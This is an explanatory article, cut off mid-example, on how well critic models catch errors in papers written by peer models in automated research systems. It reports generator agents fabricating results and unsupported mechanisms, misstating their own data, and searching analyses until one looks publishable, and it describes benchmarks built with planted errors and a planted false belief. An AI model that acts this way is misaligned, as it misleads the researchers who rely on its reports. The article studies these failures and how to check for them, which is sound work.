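# Whether critic models catch errors made by peer models in automated research

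## How generator and critic models divide research work

Automated research systems use large language models to carry out scientific work with little human help. A typical system proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs an experiment, and drafts a paper on the outcome. Many systems then have a model check the work for faults before anyone relies on it. The model that does the research is the generator, and the model that checks it is the critic, which some systems call a reviewer, referee or verifier. When the two are about equally capable, the generator is the critic's peer model.

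The problems a critic can find depend partly on what it is shown, which varies considerably between systems. In 2026, *Nature* published papers on two contrasting systems. The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI and several universities, does machine learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. Google's AI co-scientist proposes hypotheses, mostly in biomedicine, and leaves the experiments to people.

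### One claim in the AI Scientist

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces a project on shortcuts. An image classifier takes a shortcut when it learns an easy cue instead of the right one. For example, if most of the sevens in its training pictures are red, it may learn the color and ignore the shape. The system hypothesized that slowing the learning of certain weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) would make a classifier rely less on such cues.

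There is hardly a separate critic at the idea stage. In one version of the system, the generator scores its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. Both versions use a literature search to remove ideas that are too similar to published work.

In the experiment stage, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, writes a plan and the code for it, and the system runs the code immediately. If the code crashes, the system marks the attempt as buggy. If it runs, the system plots the results and sends the plots to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, which checks them for problems such as missing legends or nonsensical axes. The system also marks the attempt as buggy if GPT-4o finds a problem. Another OpenAI model, o3, criticises the code after the run. The system stores all this feedback with the attempt, then repairs some of the buggy attempts and extends some of the working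 ones. In the shortcut project, it began with coloured digits, fixed a training crash, added photographs of faces and birds, and finished with ablations, which are runs that change or remove one component to see how much it contributes.

Critics at this stage see the code or the plots. GPT-4o criticises the plots and also picks which working attempts to extend, based on performance figures, training behaviour and plot quality. At the end of each stage, a language model picks one attempt to carry forward. A bug that crashes the program is exposed immediately, but because selection depends partly on performance, a bug that inflates the accuracy could make an attempt look like the best candidate unless o3 notices it.

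A reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 writes the paper from the notes and plots, then revises it over several cycles using feedback from formatting checks and from GPT-4o, which compares figures with their captions. The finished PDF goes to the Automated Reviewer, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini. This critic receives the manuscript and the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It writes five independent reviews and then, acting as an area chair, uses them to decide whether to accept or reject the paper.

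The model o3 judges the code before a paper exists. The Automated Reviewer, which uses o4-mini, later judges the manuscript without seeing the code, data or logs. If the paper doesn't match the code, the reviewer can detect this only from clues in the text.

The use of the critic's verdicts has varied. In the system's first version, *The AI Scientist* (2024), the reviews selected the best ideas for an archive on which later projects could build, so the critic's verdicts influenced the next round of research. In the 2026 work, Lu and colleagues used the reviewer chiefly to compare configurations of the system, and people decided which papers to submit. For a trial at a workshop of ICLR, another leading conference, the team filtered the outputs at every stage and chose three manuscripts, checking among other things that the code correctly implemented the idea. Human reviewers gave one manuscript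 scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team withdrew its papers afterwards as planned. The trial produced a real result for the generator but only weak evidence for the automated critic, because people with access to the code had already done the checking that the critic could not do.

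### One claim in the AI co-scientist

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of several agents that all run on the same Gemini 2.0 models but have different instructions. In one trial, microbiologists asked the system how a family of mobile genetic elements, which carry genes for antibiotic resistance, came to be in so many species of bacteria. Its top-ranked answer was that the elements interact with the tails of many different phages (viruses that infect bacteria), which widens the elements' range of hosts.

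Each hypothesis of this kind goes to a Reflection agent, which Google DeepMind (2026) calls a "virtual peer reviewer". Its inputs grow as the hypothesis advances:

- An initial review works from the hypothesis alone, with no search tools, and throws out obvious failures.
- A full review adds a web search and the articles it turns up.
- A deep verification breaks the hypothesis into assumptions and sub-assumptions and judges each one out of context, then asks whether any false one is fundamental.
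- An observation review asks whether the hypothesis explains earlier experimental findings better than existing accounts do.
- A simulation review steps through the proposed mechanism or experiment in search of the point where it would fail. This rests, as Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge, on the assumption that the model has an internal picture of science good enough to simulate with.

A Ranking agent then runs a tournament. Every hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200 on the Elo scale used in chess, and its rating rises or falls through pairwise comparisons. The leading hypotheses go through a simulated debate of several turns. An Evolution agent writes revised versions of the leading hypotheses. Each revision joins the tournament as a new entry while the original stays in, so a bad revision cannot replace a good idea. A Meta-review agent adds recurring criticisms to the other agents'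 instructions.

A scientist makes the final decision, reading the ranked list and picking what to test. In a study of leukaemia drugs, this took about three hours. The human step matters because a tournament only ranks its entries, so one comes first even if all of them are wrong. In the bacterial case, an outside check already existed because the microbiologists had discovered the same mechanism in experiments they had not yet published.

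Gottweis and colleagues also tested the critics separately. They gave the Reflection agent ideas from published papers, which should score low for novelty. It gave them an average of 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it. The critics were worse at judging correctness. On a dataset the team built, feedback from the Meta-review agent raised the reviews' AUC, the chance that a correct solution scores higher than an incorrect one, from 0.521 to 0.597. Random scoring would give 0.5. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0, which was old by the time the paper appeared, so these figures probably understate what a current critic can do. The critics may have done better on novelty because a search can settle whether an idea is old, while they had no comparable way to look up whether it was right.

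### The same model, a fresh copy, or another family

"The critic" can stand in three quite different relations to the generator.

A model can criticise its own work, as the AI Scientist does when it scores its ideas or revises its draft. This takes little compute and catches some slips. But the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that self-critique does not by itself guarantee an independent check.

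A system can instead start a fresh copy of the same model with a new task, as the co-scientist does with its Reflection agent. The agent is instructed to find faults in work it did not write, but its knowledge and blind spots come from the same training as the generator's.

The critic can also belong to a different model family, meaning a group of models from one developer that share an architecture, training data or a parent model. A single pipeline can use critics from the same developer as the generator and from a different one, as when OpenAI's o4-mini reviews a paper written by OpenAI's o1 and OpenAI's o3 criticises code from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes another variant in Station, an environment where AI agents pursue long research projects. Every 50 time steps, the system switches an agent's model to OpenAI's GPT-5.5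 for three turns and instructs it to review the agent's past work as an outside human expert. The designers say they do this because they observed that GPT agents tend to be more rigorous and more neutral. Because the switch changes both the model and its role, it would be hard to tell which change helps. The choice of family matters most if similarly trained models tend to make errors on the same items, a pattern known as correlated errors.

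Not every system lets its critic decide whether to accept a result. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) sorted 139 public code repositories by what accepts or rejects a candidate result. In 48 it was a program, such as a test with a numerical score; in 33 it was a language model; and in 19 it was a program with an optional model check inside it. The remaining 39 had no acceptance mechanism. The collection includes benchmarks and software libraries as well as working agents, and the scheme has no category for a human judge, so these are not shares of working systems. They do show that it is common for a language model to decide whether a result is accepted. Outsiders often lack the material to check such decisions. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution records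 needed to reproduce a run.

### Four kinds of fault

Evidence of different faults is found in different places. Suppose the shortcut project had ended in a paper claiming that slower learning raised accuracy on the hardest group of bird photographs from 70% to 80%, and that the paper had the following faults.

- **A fabricated result** is a reported number or outcome that the experiment did not produce. The log shows 72%, or the run never took place, and the paper has 80%.
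- **A fabricated mechanism** is an explanation that the generator presents as established although its evidence does not support it or even contradicts it. Accuracy really did reach 80%, and the paper explains that the network stopped using the background of the photographs. No run measured what the network was using.
- **Code that departs from the paper** gives a genuine number for a different experiment. The paper describes a penalty on fast-learning weights; the program computes the penalty and never applies it during training.
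- **An ordinary mistake** is a slip in calculation, reasoning or reporting that does not amount to any of the above. The authors average five runs and divide by four, or cite the wrong paper.

"Fabricated" does not imply intent to deceive here, because a language model can produce a fluent, unsupported explanation without doing anything that corresponds to lying. An unsupported mechanism is not fabricated if it is presented as a hypothesis, as the co-scientist's account of phage tails was. The same account in a results section, with no experiment behind it, would be fabricated.

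These categories overlap in practice, since a single bug can produce a wrong number and lead to an invented explanation for it. Lu and colleagues report that the AI Scientist's common failures include incorrect implementations of the main idea, errors in experimental code, and hallucinations such as inaccurate citations. A careful reader may spot a bad average from the paper alone, but the unapplied penalty is visible only in the code. The invented mechanism may leave no trace anywhere, because nobody ran the experiment needed to test it.

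### Measuring what a critic catches

Suppose a generator writes 100 drafts, of which 20 contain a serious flaw. A critic reads them all and flags some.

| | Critic flags | Critic passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed drafts | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound drafts | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Recall is the share of flawed work that the critic flags for its actual flaw, here 16 of 20, or 80%. If a draft contains an invented number and the critic complains only about a figure's legend, that does not count as a catch. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound work that the critic flags, 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 16 of 24, or about 67%.

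Users of the system will mostly care about the drafts that pass. Of those 76, 4 are flawed (5.3%), compared with 20% of all drafts before review. The 5.3% depends on the generator as much as on the critic. If 50 of the 100 drafts had been flawed, the same critic would have caught 40 of them and passed 55 drafts, 10 of them flawed (18%). High recall is therefore little help in judging how far to trust the papers that pass unless one also knows how often the generator produces flawed drafts.

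Lu and colleagues compared the verdicts of the AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer with real ICLR decisions. For papers from 2017 to 2024, they reported a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) of 69%, against 66% for human reviewers in a separate experiment on consistency. The Automated Reviewer rejected 17% of the papers that the conference had accepted, and it accepted 45% of those that the conference had rejected. Among rejected papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in its training data, it accepted 52%. Since the conference had rejected about 65% of the earlier papers, roughly half of the earlier papers that the Automated Reviewer accepted were ones the conference had rejected. The human reviewers erred more often in the other direction, accepting 17% of rejected papers and rejecting 52% of accepted ones. Conferences reject papers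 for being uninteresting as well as for errors, so even perfect agreement with their decisions would not show that a critic can find a fabricated result.

How much a critic adds is in dispute. One view is that a separate critic makes automated research more reliable, because a model whose only task is to find faults will notice errors that the generator missed or had no reason to look for. Another is that a critic without the underlying evidence cannot recognise a fabrication, because a false explanation can be as coherent as a true one. A third is that models with similar training share errors, so one model's approval of another's work is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judges.

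## The case for giving criticism to a separate model

The argument for separate critics starts from the fact that checking work is often easier than doing it. Suppose a paper rests on 50 steps, and the generator gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others. Only about 36% of its papers will be free of error. A critic only has to find one step that fails, and once it has pointed to that step, a person or a program can often confirm the fault quickly. For example, checking a counterexample to a theorem may take a minute, even if finding it took weeks.

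This works less well if the critic raises many false objections. A critic that wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps will make about one false objection per paper, and someone has to sort the good objections from the bad. A critic's objections are also more useful than its approval, because there is no quick way to confirm that it was right to raise no objection. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a set of AI tools for economic theory, treats each of its verifier's findings as a lead for a human to follow up. It warns that when a verifier fails to break a claim, this shows only that the attempts it made were unsuccessful.

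Supporters also argue that a separate critic is less biased toward the generator's conclusion. By the time a generator drafts a paper, it is working from a long record of its own plans, repairs and interpretations, and the easiest continuation is one that agrees with them. A critic in a new session has no such record. *Cross-Context Verification*, a paper on detecting whether models have memorised benchmark answers, offers weak evidence for this argument. In its pilot experiment, work passed from a worker to a verifier to a director, and the later roles confirmed what came before every time. The paper concludes that restricting what a checker sees matters more than adding stages, but its main study covered only nine coding problems and one model. If that conclusion is right, a critic may do better without the generator's account of what its code and data mean, although it still needs the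 code and data themselves.

Separating the roles also lets developers train and score each one on its own. They can reward a critic for finding faults that turn out to be real, and measure its recall without also measuring how well it writes papers. These scores can go out of date. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifiers in reinforcement learning where the verifier's verdict serves as the reward. It found that the harm from a verifier's errors depended less on how often they occurred than on whether the model in training could find and reproduce them. The errors also shifted as that model improved. It therefore recommends measuring a verifier on the outputs of the model it will actually check.

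These arguments support making criticism a separate role, which a fresh copy of the generator could fill. They don't by themselves show that the critic must come from another model family.

### From critiques of summaries to critiques of papers

In an early study of model-written criticism, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI language models to critique summaries, including the models' own. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some in summaries written to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. The team also compared how well a model could tell good answers from bad ones with how well it could explain what was wrong. The results suggested that even large models could recognize faults they did not put into words, so a critic's written objections may understate what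 it can detect.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to critique computer code, partly on ChatGPT-written code into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. When the code contained the generating model's own errors instead, evaluators preferred the critic's comments to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone, while catching a similar number of real bugs.

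In both studies, a person read the criticism and decided what to do about it, but an automated research system may pass it straight to another program. Critics now also have to follow a claim through a whole paper, whereas earlier ones read a summary or a short piece of code. The best current results come largely from general models with no special training as critics.

### The CRED benchmark

The clearest evidence of progress comes from economics. Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), at the University of Zurich, uses AI to write papers on the effects of taxes, subsidies, laws and regulations. According to a summary of Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, Claude Opus 4.6 generates the ideas, fetches the data, runs the analysis and writes the paper. Eleven models from seven providers then rank, review and audit the work, and no model evaluates its own. The project produced 1,000 papers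 between January and April 2026, too many for its staff to check by hand.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested whether AI models could do the checking. They first wrote a codebook called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which defines the kinds of error a verifier should report, and then measured each verifier's recall on those kinds of error. The codebook, now in version 0.92, covers what they consider the most important errors in policy evaluation, and they expect to revise it. A verifier could have perfect recall on this measure and still miss kinds of error that CRED leaves out.

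In one of their examples, a paper reports that it downloaded data from the US Census Bureau, used a two-way fixed effects regression (which removes stable differences between places and changes common to all of them), and found an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. A critic can question the choice of regression from the text alone, but it would need the code and the data to establish that the data came from the Census Bureau or that the p-value was 0.02. The headline recall figures don't separate errors caught by reading from errors caught by recomputing, so they don't measure how well a text-only critic performs.

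On papers with a single error, recall rose quickly. About eighteen months before the study, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, detected around 30% of errors. By February 2026 the best models caught five in six, and in July 2026 OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%. The lowest cost of achieving 50% recall fell about 90-fold in a year. Ensembles built mostly from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were also highly cost-effective. At these prices, a laboratory could run several critics on every draft.

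A critic can raise its recall by flagging almost anything, so its precision matters too. To measure precision, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge whether flags from Codex 5.5 high were valid. That configuration had the best recall when they chose it, but their 99% recall result comes from a different one.

Recall also fell when a paper contained more than one error, which is a serious limit for generated papers because many seem to contain several. A critic that independently caught each error 99% of the time would find all the errors in a ten-error paper only about 90% of the time. At five in six, the February figure, it would do so about 16% of the time. *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*, an *Economist* article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran an AI verifier over the 1,000 APE papers. The verifier found errors in every paper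 and at least one severe error in 842, in some cases one that invalidated the headline result. These counts include any false alarms the verifier raised, but they suggest that a paper with exactly one error is an unusually easy case.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found the verifiers' confidence scores too poorly calibrated to decide when a paper could go without human review. If a verifier that reported 95% confidence were right 95% of the time, a laboratory could release the papers the verifier passed with high confidence and send only the doubtful ones to people. With these verifiers, a laboratory would know roughly how many errors the verifiers miss on average, but not which papers contain them.

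A test in medicine found similar recall. A team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave 15 language models clinical-trial papers containing deliberate errors of method, such as a flawed procedure for randomly assigning patients. The papers came from a 2008 study of 607 human reviewers. According to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, the weakest model found more than half, and the human reviewers had found 27%. The comparison with the reviewers is unfair because nobody had told them to list every error, and many may have stopped at the first flaw serious enough for rejection. The models are unlikely to have simply memorised the errors, which had been in the literature for years, because recall reached 99% in a further test on 58 trials published in 2026.

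### Tests designed to break a hypothesis

Besides looking for mistakes in what the generator wrote, a critic can work out what else would have to be true if a claim were right, and check that too. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that this should be the standard for claims that AI agents draw from existing data. Under their "falsification-first" standard, a result isn't complete until it comes with the best attempt to refute it. The attempt includes proposing other explanations and running checks that should fail if the finding comes from confounding, biased selection of subjects, measurement error or an arbitrary choice of analysis. They also want publishers to require a runnable analysis package with each paper and to encourage reviewers to use an agent to test its main claim.

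Their case is mainly about time. Researchers always knew they should try harder to break their own findings, but each check took time they could have spent writing another paper. An agent that produces analyses in very little time can attempt refutations just as quickly. Without such attempts, faster analysis makes matters worse. Tests reject a coding agent's bad programs, but an agent analyzing a fixed dataset can keep trying analyses until one looks publishable.

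In a small demonstration using a US health survey from 2017–2018, Fa and Culjak told one agent to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood had fewer symptoms of depression, and another to find no correlation. Both could choose the sample, the weighting and the variables to adjust for, as long as the choices were defensible. The first agent reported that each additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower, p = 0.0006). The second reported essentially no relationship (p = 0.855).

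The two results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent gave its estimate per 1 nmol/L. Converted to the first agent's scale, the interval runs from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent chose an analysis too imprecise to detect an association that small, so it didn't show that the association was absent. Critics therefore need scrutiny as much as generators do, since an agent told to refute a claim can produce a failed replication just by analysing the data less precisely. A refutation attempt counts against a claim only if it would probably have detected the effect had it existed.

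Fa and Culjak say that the agent that produced the analysis should also criticize it. Their proposal therefore supports making criticism a separate task with its own instructions, but gives no reason for or against assigning that task to a different model.

POPPER, a system that Huang and colleagues describe in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025), divides hypothesis testing between agents. One agent derives a measurable implication from a hypothesis and designs a test of it. Another writes and runs the code for the test. The system then combines the result with those of earlier tests and either stops or designs another test. Fa and Culjak cite a comparison in which POPPER validated hypotheses about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians, in a fraction of the time.

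An agent that keeps testing a false hypothesis will eventually get a positive result by chance. If it runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. POPPER deals with this by turning each test's p-value into an e-value.

An e-value measures evidence against a null hypothesis, which is usually the claim that there is no effect. It is a non-negative number calculated from the data so that its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose you bet one dollar against the null hypothesis at fair odds. The e-value is the number of dollars you hold afterwards. If the null hypothesis is true, you can't expect to make money, and the chance of ending up with 20 dollars or more is at most 1 in 20. Rejecting the null hypothesis only when the e-value reaches 20 therefore keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%.

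If you take your winnings from one fair bet and stake all of them on the next, the payoffs multiply. One standard way to convert a p-value is e = 1/(2√p). Suppose three tests give p-values of about 0.0156, 0.04 and 0.04:

- The first test gives an e-value of 4, so the running total is 4.
- The second gives 2.5, and the total becomes 4 × 2.5 = 10.
- The third also gives 2.5, and the total becomes 10 × 2.5 = 25.

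The total is now above 20, so the agent can stop and reject the null hypothesis, although none of the tests would have been enough alone. Weak results lower the total. A p-value of 0.5 converts to about 0.71, so two such results before the last test would have cut the final figure from 25 to 12.5.

Multiplying e-values is valid only if, when the null hypothesis is true, each new e-value has an average of at most 1 *given everything seen so far*. Using independent data for every test satisfies this condition. The agent may use earlier results to choose its next test, and it may stop as soon as the total reaches 20, but it must count every test it runs and can't count the same evidence twice. For example, a 1-dollar bet that pays 4 dollars a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise is fair. An agent that runs this test on one dataset under three different names will end up with either nothing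 or 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 dollars, so it will reject a true null hypothesis 25% of the time instead of at most 5%.

An agent working from public databases could easily break these rules by accident. Two of its tests may use overlapping records. It may also have read papers about a dataset during training, and so have in a sense seen the results before choosing the test.

An agent can get the statistics right and still choose the wrong test. In the shortcut project, suppose the hypothesis is that slower learning makes the classifier ignore the background of bird photographs. An agent reasons that accuracy on the hardest photographs should then rise, tests this implication on three independent sets, and gets a total of 25. It can safely conclude that accuracy rose, but accuracy might have risen for some other reason while the classifier went on using the background. The 5% guarantee covers the hypothesis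 only if the implication would be false whenever the hypothesis was false. A better test would swap the backgrounds and check whether the classifier's answers change.

POPPER has a language model judge the relevance of each proposed test, so its strict statistical guarantee depends on a critic's judgement of what the hypothesis implies. Fa and Culjak point to one of POPPER's false positives, in which an agent can find a significant link between genetic variants and a gene's activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and take it as evidence of regulation where there is none. They add that POPPER's "experiments" have so far been analyses of existing data, which can't rule out an explanation the way a new intervention can.

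Mathematics has the same problem. Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, examined ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 with proofs that a computer can check in the formal language Lean. Software can confirm that each proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the question mathematicians had asked. Four weeks later, one result was still in dispute for that reason. The proofs totaled 20.6 megabytes, while the statements that people had to audit totaled 55.6 kilobytes. Checking had become far easier than producing, as supporters of separate critics would predict, but the small part that software couldn't check still needed an expert.

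### Whether planted errors stand in for real ones

The main objection to the recall figures is that an error planted in a finished paper differs from one that was there from the start. Say an experimenter takes a sound paper and changes 72% to 80% in a table. If the abstract and a figure still have 72%, a critic can catch the error by comparing them. If a generator wrongly concludes that the accuracy was 80%, it will put 80% in the table, the abstract and the figure, and explain why the accuracy was so high. A critic can't find that error by comparing parts of the paper.

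Some benchmarks plant errors that are local by design. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) includes flipped signs, altered subscripts and changed numbers, which a reader can catch within a single equation, as well as errors in claims and experiments. A manual check of 40 insertions found that only 33 were clearly valid errors. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their critic had worked on errors confined to one place, while real mistakes may be spread across an answer.

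Many planted errors are easy to find. *FLAWS* (2025) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro insert errors into papers, then filtered out those that were invalid or too easy to find. In an extension to fields outside machine learning, only 7% of GPT-5's insertions and 32% of Gemini's passed this filter. On a benchmark without such a filter, a critic could score high recall mostly by catching easy errors.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in 10 papers, acknowledges that nobody knows how well such results carry over to naturally occurring errors. It suggests weighting each type of planted error by how often it appears in a random sample of real papers. It also cites work by Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago, whose best system recovered 71.6% of the errors inserted into papers from eight subject areas. That is well short of 99%, which shows how much the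 figure depends on the papers, errors and systems tested.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* collected 91 real errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. In 2025 the best model found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of its flags matched a recorded error. The first reasoning models scored about 30% on CRED, so the gap between the two kinds of benchmark may not have been very large at the time, though the fields and scoring methods differ too much to be sure. Models have improved a lot since then, so the 2025 result is weak evidence of what they can do now.

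A more recent test is less encouraging. For *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) gave several models four published theory papers whose errors he had helped to identify or correct. He used Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro for three of them. One paper defined a "bubble" inconsistently throughout, an error that can't be found by checking any single equation. No model located a true error without substantial human guidance, although ChatGPT Pro sometimes produced counterexamples and corrected proofs, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026). The models may have had an unfair advantage, because the corrections had already been published. Four papers is a small sample, but the result suggests that a model can be good at confirming a suspected flaw and still be poor at finding one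 without guidance, which bears directly on the claim that checking is easier than producing.

Defenders can point to cases where critics found real errors unaided. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own research areas. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed that all five were real. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, a later model than those in Toda's test, found one of them in a proof from his own 2023 paper. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that its checker, run on published AI papers, could propose correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model rerun the calculations behind 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of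 the articles or their appendices, though a discrepancy need not affect a paper's conclusions.

This is good evidence that critics can catch errors that no experimenter planted. It doesn't show that they have high recall, because nobody knows how many errors remain in the papers that Castillo-Ramirez's AI passed. These papers were also written by people, who make mistakes but have usually run the experiments they describe, whereas a generator may describe an experiment that never took place.

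Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories assessed 135 AI-written papers and found integrity defects in 114, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*. None met all the criteria that scientists had set. The report presents this as a sign of the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

The better reply to the objection is that a critic can try to falsify the paper's claims. A generator can make its abstract, tables and explanation agree with one another, but it can't make them agree with the result of a test it wasn't told about. If a critic swaps the backgrounds of the bird photographs and the classifier's answers change, that is evidence against the paper's claim that the network ignores the background, however consistent the paper is. This reply works only for a critic that can run the test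 or get someone else to run it. A high score on planted errors doesn't show that a critic restricted to the manuscript could find the same problem.

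## The case that critics cannot recognise an invented mechanism from its explanation alone

Suppose the paper from the shortcut project says that accuracy rose because the network stopped using the background, but nobody swapped the backgrounds to check. The paper could be worded identically whether the explanation was true or false, so no critic, however capable, could tell which from the paper alone.

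Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, put this in terms of probability. Let T mean that an explanation is true and C that a critic finds it convincing. By Bayes's theorem:

odds of T after approval = odds of T before approval × P(C | T) / P(C | not T)

Suppose half of a generator's explanations are true and a critic approves 90% of the true ones. If it also approves 80% of the false ones, the ratio of the two approval rates is 1.125, and approval raises the probability that an explanation is true from 50% to only 53%. If it approves just 10% of the false ones, the ratio is 9 and the probability rises to 90%. The value of the critic's approval therefore depends mostly on how often it approves false explanations. Kamitani and Shirakawa expect critics to approve false generated explanations often, because developers train language models to write what people find plausible.

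They also argue that information about the truth enters a project through its data. Later steps, such as writing and judging the paper, can lose that information but can't add to it. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory. Asking another model to grade the paper therefore adds no evidence unless that model has information from somewhere else.

Critics usually recognise an invented mechanism from its explanation, because they have learned a lot of science in training. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested this knowledge on two machine learning benchmarks whose published tables already contain the results of all the relevant experiments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rated claims about the benchmarks without seeing the tables. Its ratings had an AUC of 0.91 on one benchmark and 0.95 on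 the other, where 0.5 is chance. Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well. So a strong critic can often tell that a claim is false without any data. But the benchmarks date from 2020 and 2021, and the models had probably read about them. A critic has much less relevant knowledge for judging a mechanism that nobody has studied before.

More capable generators may not make the critic's job easier either. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested whether seven models' justifications for their answers to maths and factual questions helped raters judge if the answers were right. It found that larger models and further training gave much more accurate answers, but the justifications became no more useful for spotting errors, and sometimes less useful.

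### Correct results with wrong mechanisms

Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave AI agents a particle physics problem to which he already knew a good answer. A simulated detector in glacial ice records light from passing particles. A muon leaves a long, straight track, while an electron sets off a compact shower of other particles. The agents had to find out whether photon arrival times at a single detector module could distinguish the two. In each episode, an agent ran the simulation at several distances, analysed the output with its own code and wrote a report, without human help after the initial prompt.

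One measure that distinguishes muons from electrons is the share of photons arriving within about a nanosecond of the first. Part of a muon's track sends light straight at the module, which produces a sharp initial burst. At 10 metres, the share is about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. The difference persists at 20 metres, but at 25 metres only about four photons arrive per event, too few for a reliable estimate from the 50 events in each run.

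An agent might instead use the spread (standard deviation) of the arrival times. Muons have the larger spread at 20 and 25 metres, but at 10 metres the two are about equal. An agent that tests the spread at one distance and explains the result with a general rule is therefore likely to be wrong at another distance.

Eulig looked for what he calls "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism". An episode counts if the result holds up on the agent's own data, but the explanation contradicts that data or claims to apply more widely than the agent's tests support. In other words, the agent defends a genuine result with a fabricated mechanism. He ran 20 episodes with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using four prompts:

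| Prompt | What the agent received | Cases with Claude | Cases with Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The research question and a free choice of distances from 10 to 25 metres | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| B | The question, three fixed distances and five compulsory steps, including a section on what could be wrong | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| C | The formula for the nanosecond measure and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
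| D | Instructions to compute both measures, with a false belief planted in the background section | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

The conference abstract of *Position* gives 4 of 8 for Gemini. The difference from the full paper is probably a Prompt A episode that the full paper excludes because both the result and the explanation were wrong. In that episode, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed almost complete separation at 10 metres, but its own data gave an AUC of 0.56.

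The agents could do the analysis when they knew what to look for. Under Prompt C, all five Claude agents reproduced the nanosecond measure and warned that it was unreliable at 25 metres. Under Prompt A, none of the five found a timing measure that worked across the range.

Most of the Claude agents given Prompt B avoided a false mechanism by offering none, so their results are weaker evidence for self-criticism than they appear. When told to challenge their conclusions, four of the five dropped timing measures, and three of those four simply counted photons. Both Gemini runs with the same instructions produced a wrong mechanism.

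The agents in the three Claude cases under Prompt A all made the same mistake. Each computed the share of photons arriving in the first 20–25% of an event's own time range. At 10 metres this gave 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper initial burst. Electron events at that distance contain about eight times as many photons as muon events, so a few very late arrivals stretch the time range and leave most of the photons in its first quarter. The burst is sharper for muons when measured with a fixed window of one nanosecond, which none of the three agents did.

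### Episode 19

The false belief in Prompt D was that more of an electron's light arrives early. All five Claude agents checked this against their data and rejected it. In episode 19, the agent then chose the spread of arrival times as its best measure. It explained that light from different points along a muon's track has an intrinsic spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds.

The agent's own table showed almost equal spreads at 10 metres, 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons, although its explanation predicts the largest difference at that distance. The agent also dismissed the nanosecond measure because it considered the direction not robust, yet the muon value in the table was higher at all three distances (0.365 to 0.170, 0.365 to 0.200 and 0.363 to 0.338).

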